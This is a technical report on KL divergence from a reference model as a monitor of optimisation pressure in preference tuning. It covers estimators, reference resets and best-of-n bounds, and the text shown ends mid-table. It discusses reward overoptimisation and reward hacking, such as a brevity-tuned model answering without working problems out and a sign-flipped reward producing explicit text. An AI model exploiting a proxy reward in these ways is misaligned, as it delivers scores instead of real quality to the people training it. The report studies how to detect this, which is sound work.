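# Divergence from a reference model as a monitor of optimisation pressure during fine-tuning

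## Preference tuning and the reference model

Divergence from a reference model measures how far a language model has moved from an earlier version of itself during training. Developers who tune a model on human preferences usually keep a frozen copy from just before tuning, called the reference model, and compare the probabilities that the two versions give to the same text. The result is a single number, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two versions behave identically and positive otherwise. Preference tuning pushes a model towards high scores on an imperfect stand-in for quality, so researchers also use KL divergence to gauge optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly training has selected for those scores. A developer could treat a large divergence as grounds for reviewing a model before release, although the strength of that evidence depends on what goes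 into the calculation.

### How preference tuning works

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses y for any prompt x. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, such a distribution is called a policy and usually written π(y | x).

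A model trained on a large body of text learns to continue a passage plausibly, but a plausible continuation may not be a good answer. Developers therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses that people have written to a set of prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports using about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned to follow instructions. The supervised fine-tuned model usually serves as the reference.

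Written demonstrations are expensive, and qualities such as tone or tact rarely have one correct answer. People often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out. So labellers choose the better of several responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. This is typically a language model whose final layer now outputs a single score, r(x, y). The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices:

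P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

If one response scores one point higher than another, it should win 73% of comparisons with the other, and if it scores two points higher, it should win 88%. These predictions depend only on the difference between the two scores. Adding ten points to every score would leave them unchanged, so a score has no meaning on its own.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward model replaces the labellers at this stage and can score millions of answers that no person will read. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

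Training on the reward alone can make a model produce garbled text. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tuned a model to continue passages from novels, using a classifier of positive product reviews as the reward. Without any restraint, both sampled continuations of one passage opened with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". To restrain the model, they added a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

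### KL divergence

Let ρ(y | x) be the probability that the reference model gives to a response. The divergence of the policy from the reference, for one prompt, is

KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(y | x) · ln[π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

where the sum runs over all possible responses. In words, it is the average log ratio of the two models' probabilities, taken over responses that the policy itself produces. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

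Suppose a prompt has just two possible answers, A and B, and the reference assigns each a probability of 0.5. After tuning, the policy assigns 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats. The term for B is negative because the policy is less likely than the reference to give that answer, but the total cannot be negative.

Swapping the two models changes the result to 0.511 nats. KL divergence is therefore not a true distance, although practitioners often say "KL distance". "Divergence" here means the version with the policy first, or reverse KL, unless stated otherwise. Real models have too many possible responses to sum over, so developers estimate the average from samples.

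Because divergence is measured on a logarithmic scale, a small number of nats can represent a large change in probability. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 10 nats in one experiment, on continuations only 24 tokens long. At that divergence, outputs sampled from the policy are about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times more probable under the policy than under the reference, as a geometric average.

### The penalised objective and its solution

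The usual training objective subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the expected reward:

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ ρ)

with both terms averaged over prompts. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave two reasons for charging it. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's outputs similar to those on which the reward model learned its scores. The second reason explains why anyone would treat divergence as a warning sign: a reward model has earned trust only on text like its training data.

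This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy is

π_opt(y | x) = ρ(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The solution keeps the reference distribution and reweights it, multiplying each response's probability by the exponential of its reward over β. The proof takes one step. Substituting π_opt into the objective turns it into β · ln Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The policy has no influence on the first term, and the second is largest when the divergence in it is zero, which happens only when π equals π_opt.

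In the two-answer example, let the reward be 1 for A and 0 for B. The optimal policy then depends on β as follows.

| β | Probability of A | Divergence from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.328 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.693 |

A weaker penalty on divergence leads to more reward and more divergence. In the last row, divergence is almost at its maximum of ln 2, the value for a policy that always answers A.

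*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as updating a belief about what to write. The reference model is the prior belief, the reward is evidence, and the optimal policy is the updated belief. With a small β, the reward model's scores count as strong evidence, whether or not they are reliable. Training only approximates the optimal policy. In experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, policies trained on two million continuations still fell well short of the best reward available at their level of divergence from the reference.

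The same formula makes it possible to do without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · ln[π_opt(y | x) / ρ(y | x)] + β · ln Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model takes the difference between two rewards. The model then predicts a labeller's choice using only the probabilities that the policy and the reference assign to the two responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the policy to make these predictions fit the recorded choices, without training a reward model or sampling from the policy.

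DPO still needs the reference model, because the model's probabilities appear in every term of the loss. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in that use of the reference. A developer monitoring a PPO run can estimate divergence from the samples generated during training, but with DPO the developer has to generate samples separately.

Choosing the reference also takes judgement. If the supervised model that generated the responses in a preference dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues build a substitute by training a model on the preferred responses. Lambert, in *Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, notes that the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model but can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. A divergence of 10 nats from one reference is not comparable with 10 nats from another.

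### History of the penalty

The idea comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while staying near a prior policy. In *Sequence Tutor* (2016; conference version 2017), Jaques, Gu and colleagues applied it to neural networks that generate sequences. They trained a network on data, froze a copy, and used reinforcement learning to improve a second network while penalising its divergence from the copy. The paper's two applications were melodies and drug-like molecules, although Lambert's textbook places this first use in dialogue agents. For the melodies, the reward came from rules of music theory, which the researchers knew could not fully capture what makes a tune pleasing.

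In 2019, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied the penalty to dialogue in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They trained chatbots on recorded conversations, with rewards based on signals such as the sentiment of people's replies and the length of the exchange. Later that year, Ziegler and colleagues combined the penalty with a reward model learned from human comparisons to fine-tune a 774-million-parameter GPT-2.

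The method's first striking result was in summarisation. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers preferred a tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model about ten times its size. In 2022 InstructGPT applied the method to general assistants, with a KL penalty at every token. Lambert describes the KL penalty as part of most RLHF implementations as of 2026, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also presents it as typical.

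### Goodhart's law and the learned reward

If the reward model were right about everything, the penalty would only hold back improvement. Goodhart's law, from economics, is the reason to expect the penalty to help. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the familiar 1996 rewording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular.

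*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, two of which bear directly on reward models. Regressional Goodhart requires only an imperfect correlation between score and quality. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get tall players, some of whom play badly, and a policy that picks responses by score will likewise pick some that the reward model overrated by chance. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves into a region where the correlation no longer holds. Divergence from the reference model is most obviously relevant to the extremal case, since it measures movement away from familiar outputs.

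A learned reward can depart from quality because labellers' choices may not match what developers want. Ziegler and colleagues found that their summarisers copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, yet labellers preferred the results to human-written summaries by wide margins. The researchers suspected that labellers were checking for copying because it was a quick way to confirm accuracy.

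The reward model may also mispredict the labellers' preferences, because it has limited capacity and is trained on relatively few comparisons, drawn from a narrow range of text. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model that Stiennon and colleagues tested scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. The reward model was biased towards longer summaries, and training a policy on its scores rewards that length.

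The score that training maximises is therefore a proxy reward, which stands in for an independent measure of quality that researchers call the "gold reward". "Overoptimisation" is the stage of training at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls.

### Penalty, limit and monitor

Developers use the divergence in three ways that are easily confused. The first is as a penalty in the training objective, where it affects every update. The penalty's coefficient, β, sets how heavily divergence is penalised but doesn't determine how far the model ends up from the reference. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so in some runs they adjusted β during training to reach a target divergence.

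A developer can limit divergence without changing the objective by setting a maximum, called a divergence budget, and stopping training when the model reaches it. In practice, this can have much the same effect as adding a divergence penalty to the objective. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) varied the penalty and found that its effect on gold reward resembled that of stopping early, though they cautioned that the result might be sensitive to their training settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes the more general point that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a KL threshold.

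When divergence is used as a monitor, the people running the training measure it to see how the run is going, and the measurement doesn't affect the training. This requires no penalty on divergence. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in most of their experiments and tracked the divergence throughout. Lambert writes in *Over Optimization* that researchers follow the metric closely, use it to compare runs, and treat a very large value as a possible sign of a bug or a broken model.

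Anyone using divergence as a monitor needs to know whether training included a divergence penalty. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at a given divergence, with no measurable gain in gold reward, which stood in for real quality. Two runs can therefore have the same divergence and the same real quality, even though the run with the penalty has a higher proxy reward.

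A more basic difficulty is that the divergence does not show whether the policy has improved. In the two-answer example with β at 0.5, the policy moves 0.328 nats towards A because the reward model scores A higher. That movement improves the policy if A is the better answer, and makes it worse if the reward model has ranked the two answers wrongly.

Ziegler and colleagues encountered a real case of this when a coding error reversed the sign of their reward. The error also reversed the sign of the penalty, and training still held the model to natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write fluent, explicit text in response to any prompt, however innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after the run had finished. Neither the formula for divergence nor the reference model contains any information about which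 responses are good. When, then, can a developer infer anything about quality from the size of the divergence?

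## Measuring the divergence

The size of a divergence means little until the developer has decided how to measure it. The developer has to choose the reference model, the prompts to average over, which model comes first in the formula, and whether to count per response or per token. Nobody can compute the formula's sum exactly, so the developer also has to choose an estimator and a number of samples. Two teams that choose differently could measure the same model correctly and report figures that differ by a factor of a hundred.

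### From an impossible sum to an average

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10¹¹³ possible responses of 24 tokens, the length Ziegler and colleagues used, and current models write far longer ones. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (2025), Amini, Vieira and Cotterell point out that the set of possible strings is infinite, and that calculating the divergence exactly is hard even for some much simpler language models.

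The developer can estimate the divergence from samples. They sample a response to a prompt from the policy and record the policy's log-probability for each token. They then run the same prompt and response through the reference to get its log-probabilities for those tokens. Subtracting the reference's total from the policy's gives the log ratio for that response, and the mean log ratio over many responses is the estimate.

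In the previous section, the policy gave the tokens of a three-token response probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. If the reference gives the same tokens 0.25, 0.2 and 0.6, the log ratios are 0.693, 0 and 0.405, and the response contributes their sum, 1.099 nats. The reference needs a full pass over every response to assign its probabilities. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that this can take a lot of compute at scale.

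### Which reference

The reference is usually the supervised fine-tuned model, which lets a developer measure how preference tuning changed the model. Measuring how far all of post-training has moved the model requires an earlier checkpoint. The monitor doesn't have to use the same reference as the training penalty, and a good reason to keep them separate is that some recent recipes change the penalty's reference during the run.

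A fixed reference holds the policy back more and more as training goes on. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) credits ProRL, a 2025 reinforcement learning recipe, with solving the resulting performance problem by periodically resetting the reference. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) also notes that regular resets can close the performance gap between training with and without a KL penalty. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) proposes an anchor based on a moving average, and *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) studies resets theoretically.

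When a developer resets the reference to the current model, the measured divergence falls to zero, although the model hasn't changed. Suppose a run has three stages, the developer resets the reference at the start of each, and each stage ends 9 nats from its reference. If the model keeps moving in one direction, the square roots of the divergences roughly add, so the final model is about (3 + 3 + 3)² = 81 nats from the original, even though no stage showed more than 9. If the stages moved the model in unrelated directions, the total would be nearer 27.

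According to the formula for the optimal policy, if the reward and β stay the same, each reset lets training multiply a response's probability by exp(r/β) again, so three stages are equivalent to one stage with β one-third as large. In the two-answer example with β at 1, the divergences from each stage's own reference are 0.111, 0.067 and 0.031 nats, so the run appears to be settling down. But the final policy's divergence from the original model is 0.502 nats, more than twice the sum of the three. A developer who resets the reference should therefore also keep the original and measure divergence from both.

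### Which prompts

Each prompt has its own divergence, and developers report the mean over a set of prompts. Training may change a model's answers to maths problems a great deal but its answers to biology questions very little. Shah and colleagues measured the divergence of a maths-trained model's checkpoints on both kinds of question because they were trying to explain differences in performance inside and outside the training domain.

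A monitor needs a fixed set of prompts that training does not use, and the set should cover the uses that matter after release. If the developer instead measures divergence on the current training batch, a rise between two checkpoints may come from harder or more open-ended prompts. The mean can also hide a large divergence on a single prompt. If 99 prompts have a divergence of 1 nat and one has 200, the mean is about 3, so the developer should also read the prompts with the highest divergence.

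### Which direction

Reverse KL, KL(policy ‖ reference), averages over text sampled from the policy, while forward KL averages over text sampled from the reference. *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows that for small changes both directions are approximately half the variance of the log ratio, so the choice hardly matters while the two models are close. It matters when training produces a kind of response that the reference almost never generates.

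Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, prove a lemma about this case. Suppose the tuned model behaves like the reference with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε does something new. Every response that the reference can give then keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of its old probability, so

KL(ρ ‖ π) ≤ −ln(1 − ε)

however strange the new behaviour is. If the reference produces that behaviour with probability q, much smaller than ε, then

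KL(π ‖ ρ) ≥ ε · ln(ε / q) − ε

and this bound grows without limit as q shrinks.

If 1% of responses shift to a behaviour that the reference produces once in a million responses, forward KL is at most 0.010 nats, while reverse KL is about 0.082. If the reference produces that behaviour once in a billion responses, reverse KL rises to about 0.151, but forward KL is still at most 0.010. Text sampled from the reference practically never contains the new behaviour, so it provides no information about how unusual that behaviour is.

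The same researchers found the effect in trained models. They tuned Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, for 300 steps on a single reward, either for correct answers to maths problems or for short responses. On 256 held-out prompts, the model tuned for brevity had a reverse KL of 4.18 nats per token, against 1.01 for the one tuned for correctness. The order was reversed for forward KL, which was 0.15 for the brevity model and 0.68 for the correctness model. Rewarding brevity had taught models to answer without working the problem out, which the original model would rarely do.

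Reverse KL also has a weakness, because it can stay small when a policy loses much of the reference's behaviour. A policy that drops half of the reference's probability mass and keeps the rest in the same proportions has a reverse KL of only ln 2, or 0.693 nats. In a simulation by Li and colleagues, a two-peaked distribution lost one of its peaks, and reverse KL was 0.689 while forward KL was 8.31. They recommend forward KL for detecting forgotten behaviour and reverse KL for detecting invented behaviour.

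Liu and colleagues observe that forward KL is rare in RLHF because it is hard to estimate from the policy's own samples. It is easier to estimate for monitoring because the reference is frozen, so a developer can generate one set of responses from it and score them with every later checkpoint.

Authors do not use the names "forward" and "reverse" consistently. *On Numerical Issues of Divergences Between Nearly Equal Distributions* (Amos, 2026) defines them by the order of the arguments when one distribution is being optimised and the other is fixed, and this report follows that usage. The convention does not help when comparing two finished models, because neither is being optimised. Anyone reporting the divergence should write it out as KL(policy ‖ reference) and say which model produced the samples.

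### Per response or per token

The log ratio of a response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, so longer responses tend to have larger divergences. If a model's average response grows from 200 to 400 tokens while its divergence stays at 0.05 nats per token, its divergence per response doubles from 10 to 20 nats.

Li and colleagues divided divergence by response length because the models they compared wrote such different amounts. A model tuned for brevity might stop after nine tokens, while one tuned for correctness wrote hundreds. Dividing by length can change which model appears to have moved further from the reference. At 4.18 nats per token, the brevity-tuned model accumulates about 38 nats over a nine-token answer. The correctness-tuned model diverges less per token, at 1.01 nats, but accumulates about 300 nats over a 300-token answer.

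Divergence can reasonably be reported per response or per token. The per-response figure is the one used in the training objective and in the theory of the optimal policy. The per-token figure is easier to compare across models and tasks, but averaging over a long response can hide a sharp change in a few tokens. Reporting both, along with the mean response length, takes little extra work.

Divergence "per token" can be calculated by pooling all the tokens or by averaging the rates of individual responses. Suppose one response has 10 tokens and another has 490, and each has a log ratio of 5 nats. Pooling gives 10 nats over 500 tokens, or 0.02 nats per token. Averaging the two responses' per-token rates gives 0.255. Li and colleagues pooled the tokens. The count should also include the special token that ends a response, since the main change in a model may be when it stops.

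### k1, k3 and the Rao-Blackwellised estimator

The mean log ratio, or k1, is the simplest estimator. Its behaviour is easiest to see with one-token responses and a three-token vocabulary, where we can compute the divergence exactly. The table also includes k3, which John Schulman proposed in a 2020 blog post.

| Token | Policy | Reference | k1 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.223 | 0.023 |
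| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.405 | 0.072 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.693 | 0.307 |
| Average under the policy | | | 0.0946 | 0.0946 |

The exact reverse KL is 0.0946 nats, and k1 averages to this value by definition. But no single sample is close to 0.0946, and token C gives a negative value. A small batch with several Cs would produce a negative estimate, even though KL cannot be negative.

Schulman's estimator corrects for this with the ratio of the probabilities taken the other way up. With r = ρ/π for the sampled token,

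k3 = r − 1 − ln r

k3 adds r − 1 to k1, which is −ln r. The added term averages to zero under π, because weighting r = ρ/π by π and summing gives the reference's total probability, which is 1. k3 therefore has the same average as k1. It is never negative, because ln r never exceeds r − 1. In the example, the standard deviation of k3 is 0.108, compared with 0.402 for k1.

This advantage depends on the two models being close. Suppose the reference gives answer A a probability of 0.9 and answer B 0.1, and training has reduced the probability of B to one in a million. The true divergence is 0.105 nats. For A, k1 is 0.105 and k3 is 0.005. For B, k3 is about 100,000. The expected value of k3 is still correct, but nearly all of it comes from an answer that the policy produces once in a million times. A developer who samples 1,000 responses will almost certainly see only A. The k3 estimate will then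 be about one-twentieth of the true figure, and the samples will show no scatter that could reveal the error. This is a serious problem for a monitor, because the estimate is too low when the policy has almost stopped producing an answer that the reference sometimes gave.

Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on a version of GPT-2 trained to write film reviews. They tuned it with DPO to make the reviews positive, took 512 opening phrases as prompts, and generated 4,000 responses to each. The table gives the mean estimate in nats and the standard deviation of estimates that use one, five or ten responses per prompt.

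| Estimator | Mean | One response | Five responses | Ten responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| k3 | 6.28 | 2.54 | 1.13 | 0.79 |
| Rao-Blackwellised | 6.76 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The spread of k3 was about sixteen times that of k1. It was worst on neutral and negative prompts, where the tuned model occasionally wrote a negative review to which the original model gave a far higher probability, making r enormous. The researchers report that the variance can be unbounded for some prompts. The variance depends on the average of r², which the chi-squared divergence measures and which can be infinite even when KL is finite.

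They attribute k3's low mean to numerical instability in computing the ratio, but the mean can be too low even with perfect arithmetic. At 6.76 nats, a typical response has an r close to zero, so k3 is about one nat below k1, and only rare responses with a huge r make up the difference. The mean of a finite sample that misses them can be as much as one nat too low. They also compute r over a whole response, whereas Shah and colleagues describe the common practice of computing k3 for each token and summing the results. Single-token ratios are usually much less extreme, so the instability in the table probably overstates the problem for the per-token version, though the example with A and B shows that a single token can cause it.

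The Rao-Blackwellised estimator did best. It is named after a theorem in statistics about replacing an estimate with its conditional average. When a model chooses a token, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The k1 estimator uses only the probability of the chosen token, while the Rao-Blackwellised estimator uses all of them to compute the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in a sampled response. It adds these divergences up along the response and averages the totals over responses. In the three-token example, it returns 0.0946 whichever token is chosen. With longer responses some error remains, because the later distributions depend on which earlier tokens the policy chose.

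The result is never negative. In the film-review test its variance was roughly half that of k1, so it needed about half as many responses for the same precision. It adds little computation. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) used it to train a Norwegian model. They called the plain estimate very rough and the overhead of this one negligible. Computing it requires both models' full distributions, so a developer who has saved only the log-probabilities of the chosen tokens cannot do so afterwards.

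Amini and colleagues also claimed a proof that the Rao-Blackwellised estimator's variance never exceeds that of k1. That is false in general, as Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), who include two of the 2025 paper's three authors, report in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*. For example, suppose the policy opens with A or B, each with probability 0.5, while the reference gives them probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. After A, the response ends under both models. After B, the policy always writes C, to which the reference gives a probability of one-third. Either response has probability 0.5 under the policy and 0.25 under the reference, so k1 always gives ln 2 (about 0.693), the exact divergence. The Rao-Blackwellised estimator replaces the first token's log ratio with its average, 0.144, then adds 0 after A or 1.099 after B. It therefore returns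 0.144 or 1.242, which average to ln 2 but are both far from it. In k1 the variations in the two tokens' log ratios cancel, but the Rao-Blackwellised estimator averages out only the first, so the second remains.

Such cancellation seems to be unusual in practice. Re and colleagues found that the estimator reduced variance for the losses and divergences they studied, across the pairs of language models they tested. They also give a weighted combination of the two estimators that, with the best weight, cannot do worse than k1. The Rao-Blackwellised estimator remains the sensible default for a monitor, with k1 as a check that takes little compute. A k3 estimate well below k1 on the same samples suggests that the policy has stopped producing some outputs that the reference model still produces.

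### Good estimates and bad gradients

An estimator of the divergence that works for monitoring can still be unsuitable for training. Training uses the gradient of the divergence to update the model's weights, and an estimator with the correct average may have a gradient that points in a different direction.

Developers can subtract a KL estimate from the reward or add it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. InstructGPT subtracted k1 from the reward, where the algorithm treats the estimate as a fixed number attached to the response. DeepSeekMath added k3 to the loss, where the software differentiates the estimate's formula. It did this as part of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each response against others to the same prompt. Differentiating the formula misses part of the weights' effect on the divergence, because changing the weights also changes which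 responses the policy will produce.

Putting k1 in the loss adds noise to training but no penalty for diverging from the reference. The reference's log-probability doesn't depend on the policy's weights, so it drops out of the gradient. That leaves the gradient of the policy's own log-probability, which averages to zero because the probabilities must sum to one.

Shah and colleagues compared all four combinations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, rewarding correct final answers. Each model wrote five responses of up to 1,024 tokens to each problem. The researchers tried values of β from 0.05 to 1.

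| Estimator | Placement | Gradient of reverse KL | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Unbiased | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | Biased | Unstable |
| k3 | Reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| k3 | Loss | Biased | Stable |

Training is stable in the last row, with k3 in the loss, because the policy is still penalised for leaving the reference. The penalty differs from the one the developer wrote down, since differentiating k3 gives, token by token, the gradient of forward KL. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss by an average of 19% on science questions outside the training domain and 6% on mathematics for the Qwen model, and by 4% and 16% respectively for the Llama model. These are relative improvements on tasks with checkable answers, and they may not carry over to training on a learned reward.

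A third formula, k2, is half the squared log ratio. In the three-token example it averages 0.085, which is not the divergence, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) confirms that k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence. But Liu and colleagues prove that k2 in the loss has the same gradient as k1 in the reward, provided the samples come from the current policy.

A developer reading a curve labelled "KL" on a training dashboard should find out which formula produced it. The software may record the term it trains on, and if that term is k2, the curve will be biased however many samples go into it. The responses used to compute the curve may also come from a slightly older copy of the model, as they often do in large training systems. Amini and colleagues correct for this by weighting each response by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one.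 For monitoring, it is simpler to stop at a checkpoint and generate new responses from it.

### How many samples

The standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent samples. In the three-token example, bringing it down to a tenth of the true divergence takes about 1,800 samples with k1 and about 130 with k3. Real responses vary for two reasons, because prompts differ from one another and because the policy can answer the same prompt in many ways. With P prompts and M responses to each,

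standard error = √(σ_prompt² / P + σ_response² / (P · M))

where σ_prompt is the standard deviation between prompts' true divergences and σ_response the typical standard deviation of the estimates within a prompt.

Suppose the standard deviation is 3 nats between prompts and 4 nats between responses to the same prompt. A hundred prompts with one response each give a standard error of 0.5 nats. Sampling ten responses to each of those prompts reduces it to 0.33, but using a thousand prompts with one response each reduces it to 0.16, so more prompts are better for the same number of responses. The spreads that Amini and colleagues report leave out variation between prompts, because they used the same 512 prompts throughout. That is appropriate for comparing two checkpoints on a fixed set, but it understates the uncertainty about prompts outside the set.

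A standard error can also be misleadingly small when a few responses account for most of the divergence. If a policy does something new in 1% of its responses, as in the earlier example, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. In that case k1 is about −0.01 nats, while the true divergence is 0.082. With 500 responses the chance falls below 1%. The Rao-Blackwellised estimator can help if the new behaviour begins with a token that almost never comes first under the reference model, because the exact calculation at that position includes that token even when the policy does not choose it.

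Drawing more samples does not remove arithmetic errors. Amos shows that when two distributions are nearly equal, rounding can erase the small differences between their log-probabilities, and standard formulas for KL then subtract large terms that almost cancel. Low precision makes this worse. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, log-probabilities around −5 come in steps of 0.031, which is about the size of the per-token divergences in the earlier example of 10 nats. Amos's examples isolate the arithmetic and do not measure its effect on real training runs. Still, a developer can easily check for errors by running the reference through the whole procedure in place of the policy. The result should be zero, so any other value is measurement error.

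### What a report of divergence should state

A usable report might read: "KL(policy ‖ reference) is 9.8 nats per response (standard error 0.2), or 0.049 nats per token pooled over all tokens. The reference is the supervised checkpoint from before the first stage of preference tuning. We sampled one response from the final policy, at temperature 1, for each of 1,000 held-out prompts. The responses had a mean length of 200 tokens and a limit of 1,024. We used the Rao-Blackwellised estimator, with log-probabilities in 32-bit precision."

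The report should state the sampling temperature, which controls how random sampling is, because the estimators require responses drawn from the same distribution whose probabilities enter the formula. Sampling at a lower temperature and then scoring at temperature 1 violates this requirement, as does using a setting that forbids improbable tokens. The report should also give any system prompt and the format in which the models received the conversation, since both change the probabilities. If the developer reset the reference during training, the report should give the divergence at the end of each stage as well as the total from the original reference. Publishing the prompts and keeping the sampled responses, with both models' log-probabilities, lets someone else recompute k1 and k3 without access to either model.

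## How reward and quality change as divergence grows

Best-of-n sampling gives the clearest reason to treat divergence as a measure of optimisation pressure. It is the simplest way to optimise against a reward model and involves no training. The developer draws n responses from the reference model, scores them with the reward model, and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Increasing n makes the selection stricter, and n also approximately determines how far the resulting distribution diverges from the reference model.

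### The divergence of best-of-n

Best-of-n leaves the model's weights alone, but the responses it returns follow a new distribution. To find the divergence of that distribution, give each response a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the reference's responses that score lower. A single response is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n has a rank below u only if all n responses do, which happens with probability uⁿ, so the density of its rank is n·uⁿ⁻¹. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of a response at rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the log ratio is ln n + (n − 1)·ln u. Among responses that win the selection, ln u averages −1/n, which gives

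KL(best-of-n ‖ reference) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 4 responses gives a divergence of 0.64 nats from the reference, and choosing the best of 16 gives 1.84 nats. Divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n, the number of responses sampled, so even large increases in n add little. The best of 1,000 is at 5.9 nats, and the best of 60,000 is at 10.0.

Stiennon et al. and Gao et al. treated this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal et al. (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that it is only an upper bound. The derivation assumes that every sample has its own rank, which fails when the same response can come up twice. In the earlier example with two equally likely answers, best-of-n returns the worse answer only if all n samples are that answer. With n = 16, the true divergence is 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.84. The true divergence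 cannot exceed ln 2 for any n.

The formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the reference model's most likely response. For n = 1,000, the error is guaranteed to be at most 0.01 nats if no response has a probability above about five in a billion. Long free-form answers may well meet that condition, but multiple-choice answers do not. When the condition isn't met, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses the reference model's probability for the selected response.

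Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gave a different proof of the same bound and extended it to other divergences. Forward KL can be as large as n − 1 − ln n, or 992 nats for n = 1,000, because the reference model often produces responses that best-of-n would almost never return.

### The square-root bound

If the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a policy at divergence K from the reference can raise the mean reward by at most σ√(2K).

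Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a short proof. It starts from an inequality that holds for any function f of the response:

E_π[f] ≤ KL(π ‖ ρ) + ln E_ρ[exp(f)]

where E_π and E_ρ are averages over the policy's and the reference's responses. The inequality follows from the solution of the penalised objective. With f as the reward and β = 1, that objective equals ln Z minus a divergence, which cannot be negative, and Z is E_ρ[exp(f)].

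Now let f = t(r − μ) for some positive number t. For a normal distribution, ln E_ρ[exp(t(r − μ))] is t²σ²/2. Substituting this and dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every positive t, so the best bound comes from the t that makes the right-hand side smallest. That value is √(2K)/σ, and it gives

gain ≤ σ√(2K)

The table compares this limit with the average gain from best-of-n when rewards are normal. Gains are in units of σ.

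| n | Divergence (nats) | Greatest possible gain | Gain from best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 1.77 |
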